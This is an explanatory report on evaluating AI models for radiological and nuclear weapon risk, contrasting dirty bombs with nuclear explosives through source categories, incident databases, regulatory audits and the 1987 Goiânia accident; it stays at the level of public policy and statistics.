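# Radiological dispersal devices and nuclear explosives as separate targets for AI risk evaluation

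## How radiological devices differ from nuclear explosives

A radiological dispersal device (RDD) is a device or act that spreads radioactive material to contaminate people or places, without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind is the "dirty bomb", which uses a conventional explosive to spread the material. A nuclear explosive releases energy through a fission or fusion chain reaction, in which the splitting or joining of some atomic nuclei sets off the same event in others. This releases an enormous amount of energy from a small mass of material in a fraction of a second. Governments have long grouped both as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Companies that develop large AI models adopted this category when they began to test whether a model could help someone make or use such a weapon, and they usually treat the "R" and the "N" as a pair.

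To measure what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, a tester has to ask what the attacker lacks, and the answer differs between nuclear explosives and RDDs. Building a nuclear explosive requires material that states guard and knowledge that they keep secret. An RDD presents lower barriers on both counts, but it is a far weaker weapon. There is still some reason to group the two, since both involve radiation and many of the same agencies deal with both.

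### The devices, and one threat that needs no device

The US Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* (2011) treats dirty bombs, which use explosives to disperse radioactive material, as one type of RDD, although many people use the two terms interchangeably. The radioactive material in any RDD decays at its own fixed rate, and the device only moves it to where people are. This is why a nuclear bomb's explosion is so much more powerful than a dirty bomb's, by a factor of millions according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*. The NRC also expects that the conventional explosive in most RDDs would hurt people more than the radiation would, and it prefers the phrase "weapon of mass disruption".

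A radiological exposure device (RED) is a hidden source that irradiates people nearby without spreading radioactive material. A sealed source can only irradiate people from outside the body unless it breaks or leaks, in which case it contaminates its surroundings and people may take the material into their bodies. An RED therefore leaves no contaminated district, whereas an RDD may leave one without giving anyone a dangerous dose. US policy nonetheless addresses the two together. Congress set up an interagency task force in 2005 to advise on the security of radiation sources, and its remit covers sabotage, theft, and the use of a source in either an RDD or an RED, according to the NRC's *Implementation Plan for the Radiation Source Protection and Security Task Force Report* (2025).

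An improvised nuclear device (IND) is a nuclear explosive rather than a radiological device. A group assembles it from stolen fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can sustain a chain reaction. "Improvised" refers to how the device is made, but it relies on the same physics as any other nuclear explosive and has the same need for fissile material.

Sabotage of a nuclear facility is a separate threat because the attacker builds no device and need not take any material away. The attacker instead tries to damage the systems that contain radioactive material already in a reactor or store, and must overcome the physical and digital defences of that particular site. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from an industry body of AI developers, lists sabotage as a separate outcome for this reason. The Forum consulted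 nuclear security experts, who repeatedly compared such risks to those facing critical infrastructure in general. Any help an AI model gave a saboteur would probably come from its skill at breaking into computer systems or planning against layered security, so a company would learn almost nothing about the model's ability to help by testing what it knows about radioactive contamination.

Specialists distinguish radiological devices from nuclear explosives when they define them, but summaries can easily blur the distinction. The US National Academies' chapter *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) lists INDs, RDDs and REDs together as devices for which terrorists may try to get hold of designs and fissile materials. Read literally, this implies that someone might seek weapons-grade uranium to make an RDD, or dirty bomb, which needs no fissile material. The National Academies surely know this,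 and the loose wording is harmless in an overview. But an evaluator who based test questions on it would wrongly treat obtaining fissile material as an obstacle to building a dirty bomb.

### Activity, dose and two kinds of injury

Discussions of radiation hazards use two quantities, activity and dose. Activity is the number of atoms in a material that decay each second, measured in becquerels. Dose is the energy that body tissue absorbs from radiation, usually adjusted for the harm that each type of radiation does and then measured in sieverts. A source of very high activity may give nobody a dose if it has enough shielding. The dose a person receives depends on the type of radiation, the distance from the source, the length of exposure, and whether the material is outside or inside the body.

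Radiation doses cause two kinds of harm. Acute (deterministic) effects follow high doses and appear in a particular person, whose doctor can trace the injury to the radiation. Long-term (stochastic) effects, such as cancer, are a matter of probability. After a low dose, any one person may well stay healthy, but a certain fraction of a large exposed population will develop such effects, and nobody can tell which cases the radiation caused. An estimate of the harm from an RDD can therefore look small or large depending on whether it counts only acute effects or both kinds, even before cleanup costs are included.

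### Materials: guarded stocks and licensed sources

States hold almost all of the world's nuclear weapons, weapons material and weapons expertise. The National Academies conclude that a terrorist organisation could carry out a nuclear attack only with a state's complicity, or after a state and its controls had failed. International rules grade nuclear material by quantity and form. Category I, which requires the strictest protection, starts at as little as 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kilograms of unirradiated uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. These thresholds set the level of protection and are not estimates of how much material a weapon needs.

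Unlike the materials needed for a nuclear explosive, radioactive sources are in common civilian use. Hospitals use them to treat cancer, factories to sterilise equipment, and inspection firms to check welds. Many are sealed in a metal capsule. Anyone who holds more than trivial amounts needs a licence, but licences are common. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026) counted 16,740 specific licences in the United States on 17 March 2026. Adding up its regional tables gives roughly 7,800 industrial licences, 7,500 medical and 700 academic, with the remainder listed as "other". The commission itself oversees only 1,824 licences. The Agreement States, which have taken over most of this regulation within their own borders, oversee the rest.

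The number of licences is a poor measure of danger, because one licence may cover a roomful of powerful sources or a single weak gauge. Regulators compare hazards using five categories set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a 2005 safety guide, bases these categories on the ratio of a source's activity, A, to its D value. The D value, which the IAEA sets for each radioactive substance, is the activity at which a source that is no longer under control could cause severe acute injury. The scenarios used to set it include exposure to an unshielded source and the intake of material that has spread. Regulators can compare the ratio across substances, so any source at 50 times its D value falls in Category 2.

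| IAEA category | Ratio A/D | Effect on a person close to the unshielded source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to below 1,000 | Possibly fatal within hours to days |
| 3 | 1 to below 10 | Permanent injury possible; death unlikely |
| 4 | 0.01 to below 1 | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | Below 0.01 | No permanent injury |

The descriptions of harm follow the NRC's *Categories of radiation sources*, and the ratio gives only a first ranking. The IAEA then adjusts for such things as the form of the material, the way people use it and the history of accidents, and it concedes that this step is subjective and that the boundaries between the categories rest largely on international consensus. Cancer therapy machines sit near the top of the scale and smoke detectors near the bottom. (Confusingly, Category 1 for sources, with an Arabic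 numeral, has nothing to do with Category I for nuclear material, with a Roman one. The IAEA guide excludes nuclear material altogether. One scale asks how badly a source could injure the person next to it, the other how closely a state must guard material that could end up in a bomb.)

Only the first two categories carry special security requirements in the United States. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), a rule the NRC proposed in April 2026, puts the number of such quantities in medical, commercial and research use at about 80,000. An undated NRC description of the national tracking system gives a slightly lower count of more than 76,000 sources, held by about 1,400 licensees. Compared with 16,740 licences, that number of licensees indicates that the more dangerous civilian sources are much more concentrated than the phrase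 "wide civilian use" suggests, even allowing for the different dates and the fact that one licensee may hold several licences.

Canada publishes a fuller breakdown. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *National Sealed Source Registry and Sealed Source Tracking System Report for 2025* lists 202,838 sealed sources at the end of 2025, including 5,863 in Category 1 and 89,376 in Category 2. Together, these two categories contain about 95,000 sources, more than the American figure even though Canada has a much smaller population. This is probably partly because Canada makes sources for the world market; it exported 16,630 that year. Four sources were stolen and four were lost in Canada in 2025. None were recovered, and all eight were in the two lowest categories.

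The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) says only that radioactive sources are easier to obtain than the materials for a nuclear weapon. It concludes that terrorists are therefore more likely to use a dirty bomb, although the risk to lives is dramatically lower. The NRC adds that the vast majority of licensed materials would be of no use in an RDD. An assessment that counts every licence as an opportunity to build an RDD therefore overstates the availability of suitable sources. Assuming that sources are as scarce as plutonium understates it, and treating the two weapons together encourages this mistake.

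The IAEA's five categories rank radioactive sources by the acute injury they could cause, so they leave out long-term health effects. The IAEA also deliberately left out cleanup costs because they vary from country to country. Most analysts expect contamination and its cost to be the main harm from an RDD. According to the National Academies' *Managing the Risks and Benefits of Radioactive Sources* (2024), a 2021 Academies study asked regulators to consider adding economic and social effects to the scheme. No national regulator has agreed, mainly because the change would have to pass a strict cost-benefit test and because it is hard to write rules around public fear. The 2024 committee was itself divided. For AI evaluators, the five categories are therefore a poor measure of how much damage an RDD would do, though they are a good measure of how dangerous a source is to hold.

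### Published knowledge and classified knowledge

Every state that has nuclear weapons keeps their design secret by law. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons in a separate category called Restricted Data. On the usual reading of the Act, this information is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has released it. This would include a correct weapon design that a private laboratory worked out by itself. Much of general nuclear physics and of the history of the first bombs is public, but building a working device also requires information that governments have tried to keep secret for eighty years.

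Information about radiation protection, by contrast, is mostly public. Tens of thousands of people work with radioactive sources and need to know what the material can do, how to avoid exposure and what to do after an accident. Firefighters and ambulance crews need some of the same knowledge because they may be the first to arrive. Keeping this information secret would injure people, so the IAEA makes its safety guides available to anyone and intends them for training courses as well as for regulators. The NRC tells the public what determines the health effects of an RDD and how to limit exposure. Even the regulations on guarding the more dangerous sources are public, and in 2026 the NRC published proposed changes to them for public comment.

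Knowledge of radiation protection is open because many people need it for legitimate work, whereas hardly anyone outside a few government laboratories has a legitimate need to know a warhead's internal design. The difference in openness has little to do with how hard either subject is, since radiation protection is a demanding field with its own degrees and professional examinations.

Some information about radiological sources and devices is still not public. The notice that invited comments on the security rules warned people not to include classified or safeguards information (the American term for protected security details). The general requirements for protecting a source are public, but the measures a particular hospital uses are not. The CNSC similarly publishes national totals but keeps the location of each high-risk source in a secure registry. Intelligence about who has been trying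 to obtain material is also closed, and the National Academies put part of their study of nuclear terrorism in a classified annex.

The boundary between open and closed information is less stable than it used to be. The Frontier Model Forum notes that civilian nuclear operators have long been open with the public, and that this may have been safer when people had to request documents one at a time and read them by hand. Software that gathers scattered public records and draws inferences from them could produce sensitive information even if no secret had leaked. The Forum is discussing nuclear facilities, but its reasoning would apply equally to places that hold radioactive sources.

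### What this leaves a company able to test

A company that wants to test whether its model gives dangerous help with nuclear weapon design needs an expert who can tell right answers from wrong ones. Only an expert with a security clearance can do this for the most important questions, and that expert may not explain the verdict to the company. The company could end up with a grade and no reasons, or with an evaluation built only from unclassified questions, which may miss the parts that are hardest for a weapon builder. At workshops the Frontier Model Forum ran in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, experts said at the outset that progress is difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information.

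The Forum's workaround was to focus on nuclear material instead of weapon design. If the principal bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material, a company can test whether AI helps people steal it without testing weapon design. This approach is reasonable for fissile material, but it does not address RDDs. The experts ranked the theft of material potentially usable in a nuclear device and the sabotage of a nuclear facility as the two most severe outcomes. Neither covers radioactive sources in civilian use, so a company that tested only for the outcomes on the Forum's list would miss the radiological threat.

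For much of the RDD question, a company can rely on experts who don't need security clearances. Health physicists (specialists in radiation protection), emergency planners and former regulators can judge whether a model's account of contamination or dose is correct. They can also judge how far an answer goes beyond an ordinary textbook and explain their reasoning so that other experts can challenge it. Outside researchers can do the same work and check the company's results. Such a team would lack nonpublic information about the security of particular sites and current intelligence on who might attempt an attack. It would also have to handle its own results carefully, because a long record of a model's best answers, sorted by specialists according to how useful they would be to an attacker, is sensitive even if every sentence in it has a public source.

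### Uplift and baseline

Evaluators use uplift to decide how much it counts against a model that it explains something anybody could look up. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model compared with what the same person can do with other available tools. The baseline is usually an internet search engine.

Take a dripping tap. Twenty people who have never mended one get an afternoon to try. Ten of them have a search engine, and ten have a search engine and an AI model. Four in the first group succeed and six in the second. The uplift is two people in ten. It would be a mistake to credit the model with all six, because about four of them would have managed without it, yet six is the only figure that a test of the second group alone could produce. (In a real trial the groups would have to be larger, since with ten people a side a difference of two could easily be luck.)

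The measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. If the first group had been given only the tap and a spanner, perhaps one in ten would have succeeded, and the same model would have appeared to help five people in ten. If a plumber had been there to answer that group's questions, the model might have added nothing. If no shop in town sells washers, nobody in either group can fix the tap, and the uplift is zero however good the advice was.

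Most people who might want a nuclear explosive have no fissile material, and a chatbot cannot supply it. Obtaining material for a radiological dispersal device (RDD) is a weaker obstacle, so advice has somewhat more room to make a difference. However, anyone with a search engine can already find the IAEA's guides and many textbooks, and a model's answer that alarms a layperson may repeat the first page of a training manual. A model may still increase what a beginner can do by picking out the right passage and explaining it, even if the information is already public, because a beginner who faces hundreds of technical documents may not know which one answers the question or may misread it. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

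Taps have one advantage as an example, which is that everybody can see whether they still drip. Nobody can let volunteers build an RDD, still less a nuclear explosive, so a trial has to score something short of the device, such as a written plan. The gap between a plan and a device is itself different for the two weapons, because the remaining obstacles are different:

| | RDD | Nuclear explosive, including an IND |
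|---|---|---|
| Materials | Radioactive sources, in wide civilian use under licence | Fissile material, scarce and almost entirely in the hands of states |
| Knowledge | Mostly public; site security and threat intelligence are closed | General physics is public; weapon design is classified |
| Likely perpetrators | Non-state groups or individuals | States, or a group that profits from a state's complicity or failure |
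| Type of harm | Contamination, disruption and cost, with few deaths from radiation in most cases | Mass death and destruction from blast, heat and radiation |

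## Recorded plots and likely perpetrators

Most of what researchers know about attempted radiological attacks comes from databases of past incidents. One of these is Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), produced by the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used POICN's counts as pass marks in a trial of an AI model. They cite 42 radiological plots in which someone apparently intended to release radioactive material. Three led to actual use. One caused 50 casualties, and none caused 100 or more.

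| Weapon type | Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | Plots that led to use | Plots with 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Radiological plots are much rarer than chemical ones, and a far smaller share of them end in use. The 42 radiological plots are too few to support much more than that. If they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of use would be about 1.5 to 19.5 per cent. They may well not be independent, since a single group can be behind many events.

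The casualty figures are weaker still, because only three of the plots led to an attack. Even if one radiological attack in three caused mass casualties, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that none of three attacks did. Gupta and colleagues call about 2 per cent a reasonable upper bound for the share of plots that become mass-casualty attacks, based on the single attack with 50 casualties among the 42 plots. That is too low for a statistical upper bound, because with a true rate of 7 per cent, 42 plots would still include no mass-casualty attack about one time in twenty.

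### What the databases include and omit

The number of plots depends on what the compilers accept as a plot. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* describes a collection of 517 events between 1990 and 2016, drawn from open sources. They include completed attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", the vaguest kind of plot. Gupta and colleagues narrowed this collection by excluding proto-plots with too little information to show real intent, such as a case where investigators found only a laptop with information about pathogens. They also excluded people who possessed a weapon but apparently meant only to threaten others with it.

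POICN covers ideologically motivated incidents but not criminal or personal ones, according to a War on the Rocks preview of the data. Someone who used radioactive material against a business rival would therefore not be among the 42.

*Non-State Actor Intent as an Indicator of Threat to Nuclear Material* (White, Whitney and Zalesny, 2017) cites the Monterey WMD Terrorism Database, which goes back to 1900 and covers threats as well as acquisition, possession and use. It has more than 130 incidents involving radiological or nuclear materials, about three times as many as the 42. Neither total is wrong, because they count different kinds of incident. Threats are especially hard to count because many are hoaxes. A false claim to have a dirty bomb shows that someone wants to frighten people, but not that they can build one. Including hoaxes makes radiological plots look more common and less likely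 to succeed, while excluding them requires researchers to judge a stranger's intentions, often from a newspaper article.

START has since compiled a longer series, which appears to continue POICN. Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, reports 593 events between 1990 and 2024. Radiological material figures in 9.6 per cent of them, or about 57 events, and attempts to acquire nuclear material in 3 per cent, or about 18. Radiological attacks and attempted attacks make up 1.7 per cent, and the last was in 2009. (Binder's wording leaves it unclear whether this is a share of all 593 events or of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks. The second reading gives five cases and fits better with the three uses in POICN. The first would give ten.)

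Fifteen years without a recorded radiological attack is some evidence that such attacks are difficult or unattractive. However, Binder's team used only publicly accessible material, so a plot that an intelligence service stopped quietly would be missing. Countries also differ in what they publish. The United States accounts for 21 per cent of the events, and for 35 per cent of the people in a companion database of individual perpetrators. Binder thinks the openness of American courts is the most likely reason for the second figure. START's researchers also still add cases from earlier years that they missed or that came to light late.

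The plots most likely to be missing from the databases are those that someone considered and then dropped. Binder knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. He thinks it possible, though undemonstrated, that many people who carried out successful conventional attacks had first looked into CBRN weapons. If so, the share of radiological ideas that end in use is well below 7 per cent, and the number of people who have had such ideas is well above the number the databases record. The missing cases matter to AI evaluators because a capable model might help plotters who gave up because the technical problems were too hard, though not those who chose a simpler weapon such as a knife.

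When the police stop a plot early, nobody finds out whether the plotter could have finished it. The 7 per cent therefore reflects the quality of policing as well as the difficulty of the task, and it cannot show how often plotters would succeed if nobody stopped them.

The database also ends before the public had access to capable chatbots, whether it runs to 2017, according to *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019), or to 2016, according to START's own page. (Ackerman also co-authored the 2026 trial that uses the data.) The plotters had a search engine at best, so the database gives a fair picture of what people managed without an AI model but contains no information about how much one would have helped them.

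### Plots that stopped at different stages

Court cases and official reports show more clearly than the totals do how radiological plots fail. In November 1995 Chechen separatists, then at war with Russia, left a container of radioactive material in a Moscow park and told a television station where to find it. They apparently wanted to show that they could get such material into the capital and to put pressure on the Russian government. They had completed every stage except dispersal. This is probably the best-known radiological incident involving a militant group, but Gupta and colleagues' rule would exclude it from the 42 if the separatists meant only to threaten.

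Dhiren Barot, a British man with links to al-Qaeda, planned a series of attacks in Britain. Most involved conventional bombs, but one of his proposals was for a dirty bomb. British police arrested him in 2004, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to murder in 2006. Prosecutors accepted that he had neither the money nor the materials to carry out the plans. He had only written proposals, which are also what participants in a trial of AI uplift produce, and much can remain undone when such a plan is finished.

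Glendon Scott Crowe, a mechanic from New York State and a member of the Ku Klux Klan, wanted to kill Muslims with a machine that would expose them to radiation. He and an accomplice sought money and equipment. Some of the people who offered to help him were working with the FBI, which arrested him in 2013 before he had a working weapon. A federal jury convicted him in 2015, and a judge later sentenced him to 30 years in prison. The machine would not have spread radioactive material, so it was not an RDD in the usual sense, although prosecutors charged him under a federal law on radiological dispersal devices. A researcher who counts "radiological" plots has to decide how to classify such a case, and in a set of 42, a few of these decisions can change the percentages.

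The Islamic State (ISIS) gained access to a cache of highly radioactive material when it captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, according to the National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024). The group repeatedly used chemical weapons but did not use this material, and Binder's data contain no radiological attack by anyone after 2009. The reason matters for judging AI risk, because better advice could have changed the outcome if ISIS members did not recognise the material or know what to do with it, but not if they simply preferred weapons that kill people at once. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

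### Who attempts which weapon

START also compiled the *Radiological and Nuclear Non-State Adversaries Database (RANNSAD)*, which sets out to profile all known non-state users and attempted users of radiological and nuclear weapons. START's *Database Spotlight* reports that the researchers found 45. All were men, most acted alone, and most came from the United States, Russia or Japan. The police or other authorities stopped most of their plots.

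Most of those who wanted a nuclear weapon were violent jihadists or members of an apocalyptic cult. The motives behind radiological plots were more varied and often more private. Besides jihadist ideology, the researchers found mental illness, a desire for publicity, personal vendettas and assassination. POICN excludes several of these motives. Lone men with grudges are therefore typical radiological perpetrators in one START database but largely absent from POICN, so the 42 plots probably under-represent the kind of person who would have only an AI model to advise him.

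Forty-five people over several decades is a small sample for a profile, and there is reason to think it over-represents lone actors. The database can only include perpetrators who were identified, and a loner who was arrested and publicly tried is easier to identify than the members of a clandestine organisation. *An Army of One*, which draws on both POICN and RANNSAD, starts from the observation that larger organisations are more likely to engage in CBRN activity. Some scholars suggest that lone actors may differ from organisations in this respect, but they lacked the data on lone actors to settle the question. Among the 541 people in Binder's newer database, which covers all four weapon types, members of formal groups (47 per cent) outnumber individuals (34 per cent), though only 19 of the 541 pursued or used radiological material. The view that radiological plotters are lone actors rests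 mainly on RANNSAD, since three of the four cases above involved a large armed organisation or someone tied to one.

An AI model would add to what these people already understood, but the databases contain little information about that. START has no information on the education of 393 of the 541 people, and Binder attributes such gaps to its reliance on press reports, which rarely contain detailed biographies. Where information exists, he finds that the vast majority of ideologically motivated CBRN perpetrators had little technical ability or experience. This is consistent with the decision by Gupta and colleagues to recruit people with only minimal training for their trial.

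The evidence on nuclear explosives is easier to interpret. In the 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian nuclear technology, and failed at each. Al-Qaeda reportedly tried to buy nuclear weapons and material and to recruit insiders, also without success. Both groups had followers, money and several years to work. According to a National Academies committee, such a group would need either a weapon from a state or an insider, or the resources and contacts to obtain fissile material, plus trained specialists, a safe place to work and enough time. A lone actor has almost none of these. The committee considers RDD attacks and sabotage to have fewer barriers. In 2014 an unidentified insider sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, which was very costly but released no radioactive material.

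A nuclear attack by a non-state group is still possible. The obstacle is obtaining the nuclear material, and the record of nuclear thefts is evidence of how hard that is.

### Stolen, lost and discarded material

A separate START database covers nuclear and radiological material that has escaped official control. It is not public, but Gupta and colleagues report that it contains 23 known thefts of high-threat nuclear material or transfers of it by rogue elements. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of these cases. Gupta and colleagues treat the other 4, or 17 per cent, as a possible success rate for thieves.

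With so few cases, the plausible range is about 5 to 39 per cent. A more serious problem is that authorities often learn of a theft because they have seized the material. Thefts that nobody noticed are not among the 23, so the share of thieves who keep what they take may be higher than 17 per cent. However, success here means only that nobody recovered the material. The amounts may have been far too small for a weapon, and no non-state group has ever detonated a nuclear explosive.

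Stolen radioactive material remains missing more often than not, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026), which summarises the agency's findings. The Canadian losses of 2025 fit this pattern. Radioactive material in general is recovered less often than nuclear material, partly because a state will search much harder for plutonium than for a weak industrial gauge.

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily, includes any event in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. It recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Accounts of the dirty-bomb threat often cite this figure, but it is misleading on its own because most of the incidents have nothing to do with crime.

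The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* sorts incidents by intent, using what the reporting state has disclosed. By the end of 2025, 359 incidents, nearly 8 per cent of the total, were confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. Another 24 per cent had too little information to determine intent. The remaining 68 per cent, more than 3,100 incidents, were probably not connected with trafficking or malicious use.

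The figures for 2024 alone are similar. The IAEA (2025) received reports of 147 incidents that year, of which 3 were probably related to trafficking or malicious use, 21 were undetermined and 123 were unconnected. Nuclear Engineering International reported that most of the 123 arose from unauthorised disposal, unauthorised shipment or the discovery of radioactive material. Typically, an owner throws away a source without permission and it is later found in a load of scrap. In 2025 states again reported radioactive material in metal recycling and in manufactured goods. These incidents can injure people and show poor control over old sources, but they are not evidence that anyone is trying to build a weapon.

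Even theft is a poor indicator of intent. States have reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, about twice the number of incidents in the trafficking and malicious-use group, so at least 371 of them fall outside that group. A thief may want the metal, or may not know that it is radioactive. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA finds that cases with clear intent are rare and largely opportunistic, involving small amounts of material and a hope of profit. A small number involved coordinated activity.

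The database has gaps. Only 32 of the 145 participating states submitted reports in 2024, according to UN News' *Alarming trends in nuclear material trafficking highlight urgent security gaps* (2025), and it is hard to believe that the other 113 all had nothing to report. The 359 incidents are therefore best read as a minimum. Better detectors and more diligent reporting can also raise the total. The label "trafficking or malicious use" covers a smuggler looking for a buyer as well as a person planning an attack.

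### Audits of source security

Audits can supplement incident records by testing what an intruder or a dishonest buyer could do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covertly tested US controls on purchases of radioactive material. Its investigators bought a Category 3 quantity, enough to cause permanent injury, from two different US vendors. They refused delivery, and the material was returned safely. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's controls did not adequately protect against such purchases.

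Two successful purchases prove that the weakness existed. The buyers were professional investigators who knew the regulations well, so the purchases do not show how often an ordinary plotter could exploit it. Even so, they weaken the assumption, behind much of the reassurance about AI, that a person with good advice still could not get the material.

GAO recommended stricter checks on buyers of Category 3 material and a more secure licensing process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed in principle with the stricter checks, and its staff drafted a rule. The rule lapsed in March 2024, when the five-member commission that heads the agency announced that it could not reach a decision. As of March 2026, the NRC had taken no further action on buyer checks and had postponed its work on the licensing process, which it expects to finish in early 2027. It also points to a notice reminding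 licence holders of their existing duty to check a buyer's authority before they transfer material.

The dispute is partly about what counts as harm. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) explains that the NRC bases its rules on deaths and certain health effects. The National Nuclear Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security also consider economic loss, cleanup and loss of access to property, and they fund measures to protect material that the NRC's rules leave vulnerable. By GAO's count, the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 radiological security recommendations it had received since 2012, while the other agencies had implemented almost all of theirs. The NRC's reluctance to impose further costs on thousands of hospitals and firms is easier to defend if only deaths and injuries matter.

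Little has changed since. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to the NRC's chairman, reports that the NRC had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations in the past year, including those on purchases of radioactive sources. The letter also reports that the NRC had implemented every recommendation GAO made to it five years earlier, so the agency does not routinely ignore GAO.

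In April 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed relaxing some requirements for the more dangerous sources, those in Categories 1 and 2. Licence holders would no longer have to repeat background investigations every ten years for staff with unescorted access, and security refresher training would be required every three years instead of every year. The NRC argues that the changes would reduce costs without weakening security. It notes that no repeat investigation has led a licence holder to withdraw anyone's access since the requirement took effect in 2013. This could mean that the staff are trustworthy, that repeat investigations are bad at finding those who are not, or that the prospect of another investigation deters misconduct. The executive order behind the revision requires final rules by 23 November 2026, according to the NRC's *Modernizing NRC Regulations for Byproduct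 Material Use* (2026).

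## What accidents, field tests and models show about harm

Only three of the 42 radiological plots ended in use, too few to show how much harm an RDD would do. Researchers have therefore relied on accidents, government tests and economic models. Nearly all of this work suggests that an RDD would cause few deaths from radiation but large costs from contamination, evacuation, clean-up and fear. The size of those costs is much less certain, but it matters for AI policy because the laws and company rules that define severe harm count financial losses as well as deaths.

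Deaths and costs can differ so much because they begin at very different doses. In 1987 four people died after an accident with a radioactive source in Goiânia, Brazil. They had received whole-body doses of about 4.5 to more than 6 sieverts, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988). The authorities considered clean-up wherever residents could expect 0.005 sieverts in the first year, about 1/900 of the lowest of those four doses. Only people very close to the material are likely to receive a fatal dose. A far larger area may exceed the clean-up level, and officials may close streets and move families out even though each resident's added risk of cancer is small.

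### The Goiânia accident

Around the end of 1985 a private clinic in Goiânia, a city of about a million people, moved to new premises and left a radiation therapy machine behind without telling the licensing authority. In September 1987 two people looking for scrap metal took the machine's source home without knowing what it was, and the source broke open. A junkyard owner bought the remains, and pieces passed among his friends and relatives. About two weeks after the theft, one of the people who had fallen ill suspected the object was the cause and took it to the public health department.

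Twenty people needed hospital treatment, and four of them died within four weeks of admission. Twenty-eight people suffered radiation burns. The authorities screened about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated, or roughly one in 450. Many of the 249 were only slightly contaminated. *The Reality of Perception* (Petterson, 1988), a study based on two research visits to Brazil, reports that 128 of them had contamination only on their clothing.

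The clean-up was far out of proportion to these numbers. Most of the contamination lay within about one square kilometre, but survey teams checked the whole city from the air and drove more than 2,000 kilometres of road. Officials evacuated 200 people from 41 houses. Workers demolished seven houses, removed topsoil and filled more than 275 lorries with about 3,500 cubic metres of waste. The work lasted until March 1988, and more than 700 people took part, according to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*, a summary in the agency's magazine.

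Goiânia is the capital of Goiás, a farming state, and buyers elsewhere in Brazil began to avoid the state's products. According to the IAEA, sales of cattle, cereals, cloth and cotton goods fell by a quarter. Petterson reports that in the first weeks the wholesale value of the state's farm output fell by 50 per cent and the prices of manufactured goods by about 40 per cent. He found no evidence that any of these products were contaminated. He puts the loss in officially recorded sales over two months at perhaps $20 million, and thinks the loss in untaxed trade was several times greater. Treating the victims cost several million dollars more.

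People from Goiânia also suffered from other people's fear. Hotels in other cities turned them away, and in São Paulo people stoned cars with Goiânia number plates. More than 8,000 residents obtained official certificates stating that they were not contaminated. Of the first 60,000 people screened, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting, diarrhoea or similar symptoms, but Petterson reports that none of them was contaminated. Brazil's nuclear commission found that 74 per cent of those screened had chosen to come because they were afraid.

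The accident did not ruin the city. The same commission found that about 90 per cent of inhabitants had suffered no significant decline in their standard of living or their circumstances at work, though it was not disinterested, since it had also licensed the clinic and run the clean-up. Petterson found that rival states exaggerated the contamination to force down the price of Goiás goods. Some of Goiás's losses were therefore gains for other states, so Brazil as a whole must have lost less than Goiás did.

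### From an accident to an attack

The Goiânia accident is good evidence of what happens after radioactive material contaminates part of a city. Whether or not the release was deliberate, officials have to find the material, decide which homes are safe and persuade people to believe them.

The death toll at Goiânia is harder to apply to an attack. It was not unusually low for an accident. The IAEA lists 80 serious radiation accidents between 1945 and 1987, with 59 deaths, 19 of them among the general public. The list excludes accidents to patients and off-site exposures from Chernobyl. But nobody in these accidents was trying to hurt anyone, so their death tolls don't set an upper limit for an attack. An attack could also kill fewer people, because those who died at Goiânia had spent days near material they did not know was dangerous, whereas people who hear that a dirty bomb has gone off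 will try to get away.

The public fear seen at Goiânia may also differ from the fear an attack would cause. The IAEA attributes much of the alarm at Goiânia to the Chernobyl disaster of the previous year. An attack might frighten people more than an accident, because the attacker could strike again. Petterson warns Americans against treating the reaction as peculiarly Brazilian, partly because, he says, the accident began among well-educated suburban people. The IAEA describes the same district as one of the city's poorer areas, with limited literacy. If the IAEA is right, that part of Petterson's argument fails, but his conclusion may still hold, because most of the buyers who stopped ordering beef and cloth lived outside the district.

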